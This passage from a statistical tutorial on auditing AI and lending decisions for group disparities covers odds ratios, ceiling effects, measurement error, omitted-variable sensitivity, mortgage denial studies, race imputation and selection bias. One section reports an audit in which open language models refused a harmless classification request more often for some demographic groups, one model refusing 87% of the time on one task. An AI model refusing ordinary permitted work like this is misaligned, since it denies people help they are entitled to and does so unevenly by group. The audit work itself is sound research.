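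The drawback is that the reduced coefficient, −3.51, differs from the raw gap, which is a log-odds ratio of −2.32 when calculated from the vote shares. The reduced coefficient compares people who are equally far above or below their own group's average on the covariates, and it would change if the auditor added another good predictor. *Comparing coefficients between nested nonlinear probability models* extends the method to average differences in probability, which are easier to explain.

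### An odds ratio is not "times more likely"

An odds ratio of 0.25 means that group B is roughly a quarter as likely to get a yes, but only if a yes is rare in both groups. Readers often overlook this condition.

| Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Odds ratio | Group B's rate ÷ group A's | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.0% | 0.25 | 0.26 | −3.0 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.40 | −30 |
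| 80% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.63 | −30 |
| 99% | 96.1% | 0.25 | 0.97 | −2.9 |

In the New York stops, an odds ratio of about 1.7 meant that officers were only 1.3 times as likely to frisk Black pedestrians as white ones. In their analysis of COMPAS, ProPublica's reporters converted their coefficients to probabilities, which kept them from mistaking an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities.

The ratio of approval rates can also mislead. In the last row of the table it is close to 1, yet the tool rejects group B almost four times as often as group A. Publishing both groups' rates prevents either misreading.

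Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, reported log-odds from an audit of refusals. They asked 16 open models how people from 15 groups would classify various texts, and counted how often the models refused this harmless request. Their logistic regression controlled for the model, the task and the wording of the prompt. The coefficient for a Black person, compared with an atheist, was 2.62, which is an odds ratio of 13.7.

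The average refusal rates were 14.67% and 4.49%, so the models refused one group about 3.3 times as often as the other. The odds ratio from these rates is 3.7, compared with 13.7 in the regression. The two odds ratios are not strictly comparable, because the rates cover only two of the regression's three tasks. But because the design balanced the groups across tasks and prompts, most of the difference is probably due to non-collapsibility. Refusals also depended heavily on the model. On one task, Llama2-13B refused 87% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B never did.

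The reference group also makes the 13.7 easy to misread. The odds ratio for a white person compared with an atheist was 8.8, from an average refusal rate of 12.34%. Comparing Black with white gives an odds ratio of about 1.5. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from mentioning either race at all.

Logistic regression also fails when an output never varies. Qwen2.5-32B refused nothing, so the fit keeps improving however far its coefficient falls. The published value of −19.34 depends mostly on the settings of the fitting procedure.

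### Ceilings and ordered ratings

A scale's upper limit can also shrink the measured gap between groups, which is called a ceiling effect. Suppose a language model would rate a weak application 8 and a strong one 12, takes 2 points off for group B, and has to answer on a scale that stops at 10. Group A's applications get 8 and 10, and group B's get 6 and 10. The average gap is −1 instead of −2, and the penalty seems to apply only to weak applications.

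If the company uses only the printed score, applicants experience a gap of −1. But the full penalty could reappear if the company asked the same model to rank them. An auditor can look for a hidden penalty by reporting the share of scores at the top of the scale and repeating the test with weaker applications.

*Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), a study of how people rate captions, includes a check of this kind. Up to 37% of the ratings for understanding were at the top of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites studies in which language models' ratings clustered in the middle of the scale instead, which can also shrink a gap.

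Ratings from 1 to 5 raise another problem, because an average treats every step as equal. Vohra and Ravikiran's difference of 0.047 points in hiring could mean that 4.7% of ratings rose by one point, or that 1.2% rose from 1 to 5. An ordinal logistic regression doesn't assume equal steps. In its usual form, it estimates one odds ratio and assumes that it applies at every cutoff (at least a 2, at least a 3, and so on). Its coefficients have the same scale problem as those from a logistic regression for a yes or no. If an employer interviews everyone rated 4 or higher, the most useful figure is the difference between groups in the share of applicants who get at least a 4.

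## What if covariates or demographic labels are missing or mismeasured?

Real records contain errors and gaps. Software may misread the dates on a résumé, and a company that never asked applicants their race may have to guess it. The demographic coefficient therefore compares people using recorded values that may be inaccurate.

### Random errors in a covariate

Suppose the tool scores the eight applicants on their true experience, but the auditor's file has the wrong number of years for most of them. The errors are random and unrelated to group, true experience or score. They average out within each group, so group B still has two fewer years on average. But they spread out the recorded years, which flattens the slope between recorded experience and score.

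Write r for the share of the within-group variance in recorded experience that is real. The slope falls from 2 points per year to 2r, and the short-and-long identity gives

adjusted gap = −6 − 2r × (−2) = −6 + 4r.

The table shows what a large dataset with the same averages and spread would give.

| Typical error in recorded years | r | Points per recorded year | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | −2 |
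| 1 year | 0.67 | 1.33 | −3.3 |
| 1.4 years | 0.5 | 1 | −4 |
| 2 years | 0.33 | 0.67 | −4.7 |

When r is 0.5, the auditor reports a gap twice as large as the true one. Random errors in a single covariate leave the adjusted gap between the correct figure and the raw gap, as if the auditor had only partly controlled for experience. With several noisy covariates, the adjusted gap can be too large or too small.

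An auditor who knows r can correct for the noise in the record. Controlling for the noisy record moved the gap by 2 points, from −6 to −4. Dividing 2 by r, which is 0.5 here, gives the 4 points that a perfect record would have moved it. If the auditor has two equally noisy records of experience with independent errors, the correlation between them within groups is an estimate of r.

Mismeasured covariates are often not a problem in audits of AI tools because the auditor has the same file that the tool used. If a value in the file is wrong but the tool used it, the auditor needs that same value to test whether the tool treats the groups differently. Errors matter when the tool had better information than the auditor, or when the audit is about people's actual qualifications.

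### Errors that differ by group

Now replace years of experience with managers' ratings of past work, using the same numbers. Suppose managers rate group B one point too low for the same work, while the tool scores the work itself. These errors do not average out. The recorded gap in ratings is −3 instead of −2, the slope is still 2, and the adjusted gap is

−6 − 2 × (−3) = 0.

The tool's 2-point penalty has disappeared from the report.

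If the tool uses the managers' ratings instead, the group coefficient is −2. But someone in group B scores 4 points lower than someone in group A who did equally good work, because the tool adds its own penalty to the managers'. In both cases, controlling for the biased rating understates the gap by 2 points, which is the slope times the bias in the ratings. A second rating from the same managers would probably have the same bias, so it would not reveal the problem.

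### How strong would a missing factor have to be?

When the auditor has no record of a factor, the resulting error is the factor's slope times its group gap, but the auditor knows neither. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) shows how to calculate how strong a missing factor would have to be to change the conclusion.

Their method starts after the auditor has partialled the covariates out of the group variable. Write R²(group) for the share of its remaining variance that the missing factor would explain. Write R²(output) for the share of the variance in output that it would explain after group and the covariates. The size of the error, as Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett explain in *sensemakr*, a tutorial for their free software, is then exactly

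SE × √df × √[R²(output) × R²(group) / (1 − R²(group))],

where SE is the coefficient's ordinary standard error and df is the number of people minus the number of coefficients.

For example, suppose an audit of 1,603 applicants controls for experience and finds a gap of −2 with a standard error of 0.5. The regression has three coefficients, so df is 1,600 and its square root is 40. Dividing the size of the gap by SE × √df gives f = 2 / (0.5 × 40) = 0.1. The robustness value is

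½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²] ≈ 0.095.

A missing factor that explained 9.5% of the remaining variance in both output and group could therefore account for the whole gap, if it worked in the right direction, but one that explained less than 9.5% of both could not. A factor that explained all of the remaining variance in output would need to explain only 1% of the remaining variance in group.

Whether 9.5% is plausible depends on the setting, so auditors often compare the missing factor with a covariate they have, asking, for instance, whether a factor as strong as experience could erase the gap. Plugging in the shares that experience explains can badly underestimate the error, so the software calculates a proper limit on it. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis* and other work have since applied robustness values to group disparities, but *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022)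 warns that earlier sensitivity methods can mislead when the missing factor is correlated with the controls.

The formula also covers several missing factors together, including nonlinear effects that the auditor failed to model. Like the limit ε in risk-adjusted regression, it shows how much error would matter, but not how much there is. It also does not show whether the missing factor is a confounder or a mediator that the auditor should leave out anyway.

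### Credit scores and the mortgage gap

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires US lenders to report mortgage applications to the government, including each applicant's race. For years, lenders dismissed audits of the public data because it lacked credit scores, the ratio of debt payments to income, and the ratio of the loan to the property's value. The government began releasing the two ratios in 2019, but not the scores.

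*How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021), an investigation for the news organization The Markup, used the new fields to analyze 2.4 million mortgage applications. In a logistic regression with 17 variables, Black applicants' odds of denial were 1.8 times those of white applicants. The article describes Black applicants as 1.8 times as likely to be denied, which overstates the difference because 1.8 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. The regression also controlled for the white share of the neighborhood's population, which could hide some of the disparity.

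The Mortgage Bankers Association's *MBA Statement on The Markup's 'Flawed Analysis' of Mortgage Lending* objected that the audit omitted credit scores, credit histories and government-backed loans. The Markup's editor answered in *Investigating Racial Bias in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021) that the federal consumer bureau had found gaps even at equal credit scores, and called for the scores to be made public.

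*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) fits linear regressions to more than 9 million applications from the confidential data for 2018 and 2019, which includes the scores. The outcome is denial, so a positive gap means lenders denied the minority group more often than white applicants.

| Covariates | Black–white gap (points) | Hispanic–white gap | Asian–white gap |
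|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Income, loan amount, county and other older fields | 8.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Also credit score | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Also the two ratios | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Also the lender | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Adding credit scores reduced the Black–white gap by 3.4 points, although that figure would change if the ratios were added first. The Asian–white gap was larger at the end than at the start. In their main analysis, Bhutta and colleagues kept only applications that had gone through one of three automated underwriting programs and added the program's recommendation as a covariate. The Black–white gap was then 2.0 points.

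A gap of this size can still be large relative to the denial rate. For conforming home-purchase loans, the kind that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy, the Black–white gap was 1.5 percentage points, and lenders denied 5.1% of applicants overall.

The 2.0 estimate is based on millions of applications and is about 20 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a missing factor could easily explain it, even with a sample that large. Lenders denied 10% of applicants, the regression explained 40% of the variance in their decisions, and 7.5% of applicants were Black. These figures imply a robustness value of just over 2% at most.

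Bhutta and colleagues also found evidence that relevant factors were missing. The underwriting programs are not allowed to use race or neighborhood, yet their rejection rate was 1.5 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for white applicants with the same recorded covariates. The programs must have used information missing from the data, such as cash reserves. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, the gap was close to zero.

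They argue that such factors explain at least part of the lenders' gap too, because lenders that were stricter with white applicants had larger racial gaps. The Black–white gap averaged 0.7 points in the least strict third of lenders and 3.8 points in the strictest third. But a uniform bias could produce the same pattern. If every lender raised Black applicants' odds of denial by 30%, the gap would be 1.1 points at a lender that denies 4% of white applicants and 3.7 points at one that denies 15%. The pattern was also about as strong for Asian applicants, though the underwriting programs gave little sign of missing factors for them.

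Both sides could cite results like these. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed study finds 'limited role' for racial bias in mortgage lending* (2022) stressed how little of the gap remained. In CU Times' *Expanded HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities Persist in Mortgage Lending* (2022), Lisa Rice of the National Fair Housing Alliance discussed a different study and stressed that disparities remained after controlling for credit scores.

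Cornerstone Research's *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending* (2025) notes that even the confidential data lack prior bankruptcies and how well applicants respond to requests for information. A bankruptcy is an ordinary omitted covariate, but responsiveness may be tainted, because a lender that keeps asking for new documents could make an applicant look unresponsive. In a survey that Bhutta and colleagues analyzed, Black borrowers were almost 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to report redoing paperwork because of processing delays.

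### Guessing who belongs to which group

Mortgage lenders are unusual in recording applicants' race. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, point out that US lenders are not allowed to collect it for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Auditors therefore guess it from names and addresses, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

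The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, relies on census data. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B, and the applicant's neighborhood is home to 0.3% of all group B members and 0.1% of all group A members. The method multiplies the figures for each group:

group B: 0.4 × 0.003 = 0.0012

group A: 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006.

The probability that the applicant is in group B is 0.0012 / 0.0018, or two thirds. This calculation assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. The auditor can then label the applicant B, or count the applicant as two thirds in group B and one third in group A.

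Random mistakes in the labels shrink the measured gap. Suppose the groups are the same size and 20% of the labels in each are wrong. The people labeled B are then 80% group B, and the people labeled A are 20% group B, so the measured raw gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the true one. In a large dataset with the same pattern as the eight applicants, the raw gap would shrink from −6 to −3.6. The adjusted gap would shrink proportionally more, from −2 to about −0.9, because adjusting for experience removes some of the real group difference from the labels but none of the random error.

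Inferring group labels from where people live can shrink or enlarge the measured gap. Suppose two districts have 100 loan applicants each, all from group A or group B, and group B makes up 80% of applicants in the north and 20% in the south. An auditor who knows only where applicants live labels everyone in the north as B and everyone in the south as A. If a tool approves 40% of applicants in the north and 80% in the south, regardless of group, the auditor measures a 40-point gap when the true gap is 24 points. If a tool instead approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, regardless of district, the auditor measures a 12-point gap when the true gap is 20 points.

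| | Tool uses only district | Tool uses only group |
|---|---|---|
| True gap (points) | −24 | −20 |
| Gap if everyone gets their district's majority label | −40 | −12 |
| Gap if everyone counts partly in each group | −24 | −7 |
| Gaps that fit the auditor's data | −80 to 0 | −52 to +28 |

The labels are equally accurate in both columns, but the majority labels overstate one gap and understate the other. Counting each person partly in each group works only for the first tool, which treats both groups alike within a district.

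Labeling errors related to income also distort the measured disparity. If the method mostly misses richer members of group B because they live in group A neighborhoods, the people it labels B will be poorer on average than the real group B. A tool that rewards income may then seem to disadvantage group B more than it does. In earlier research that Kallus and colleagues cite, using guessed labels tended to overstate disparities in mortgage data, and the results depended heavily on the confidence threshold for assigning a label.

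The last row of the table uses their approach, which is to report every gap consistent with the data. For the first tool, the north has 80 people from group B, 20 from group A and 40 approvals. At most 20 approvals can belong to group A, so group B has between 20 and 40. In the south, group B has between 0 and 20 of the 80 approvals. In total, group B has between 20 and 60 of the 120 approvals, and group A has the rest. Each group has 100 people, so the gap is between −80 and 0 percentage points.

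In general, if a share b of a district's people are in group B and a share y get approved, the share who are both is between

max(0, b + y − 1) and min(b, y).

Kallus and colleagues proved that even unlimited data of this kind cannot narrow the range to a single gap, unless the names and addresses perfectly predict either group or approval. An auditor can get a single figure by assuming that group and approval are unrelated among people with the same name and address, but that assumption rules out the kind of bias in the second tool. The range was wide in their mortgage example, which used location and income to predict race, and narrow in a study of drug doses, where genetic markers predicted race much better. These ranges apply to raw gaps and to gaps in error rates, not to a coefficient from a regression with covariates.

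Controlling for neighborhood is especially risky when the demographic labels are guessed from addresses. The coefficient then depends only on the part of the guess that comes from the surname. The example with two districts uses no surnames, so the regression could not estimate a demographic coefficient.

Some people leave race blank even when a form asks for it. Race was missing for 1.2 million of the 9 million mortgage applications in Bhutta and colleagues' main data. Lenders denied 15% of those 1.2 million, compared with 8% of applications from white applicants and 18% of those from Black applicants, so dropping the applications with missing race could distort the gap.

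### When an earlier stage removes people

A tool's records may include only people who passed an earlier screen. Suppose groups A and B each have four applicants, with skill levels of 40, 50, 60 and 70. The tool's score equals skill, minus 8 points for group B, so the gap would be −8 if the tool scored all eight. But it scores only those who pass an interview, and the auditor has no measure of skill.

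| Skill needed to pass the interview | Average score in group A | Average score in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 for both groups | 60 | 52 | −8 |
| 50 for group A, 60 for group B | 60 | 57 | −3 |
| 50 for group A, 70 for group B | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| 60 for group A, 50 for group B | 65 | 52 | −13 |

If the interviewer demands more of group B, the remaining applicants from that group are more skilled, which offsets the tool's penalty. Two biased stages can therefore make the tool look fair or even seem to favor group B. If the auditor could control for skill, the adjusted gap would be −8 in every row.

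Selection also affected the mortgage data. The raw Black–white gap was 11.6 points among all applications but 9.1 points among those that went through the underwriting programs. Lenders denied most of the applications that did not go through the programs, and minority applicants were more likely to be in that group. After adjustment for all covariates except the program's recommendation, the two gaps were 2.7 and 2.4 points, so selection mattered much less for the adjusted gap.

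Selection can also weaken a check on the accuracy of covariates. Bhutta and colleagues tested whether lenders understated minority applicants' incomes by comparing the lenders' figures with what borrowers reported in a survey. They found no sign of it, but the survey included only people who got a mortgage, so it missed applicants whose lender understated their income and then denied the loan.

An auditor with access to an AI tool can run it on the applicants who failed the interview. This would recover the −8, but it would not measure the interview's effect on those applicants, so the interview needs its own audit.
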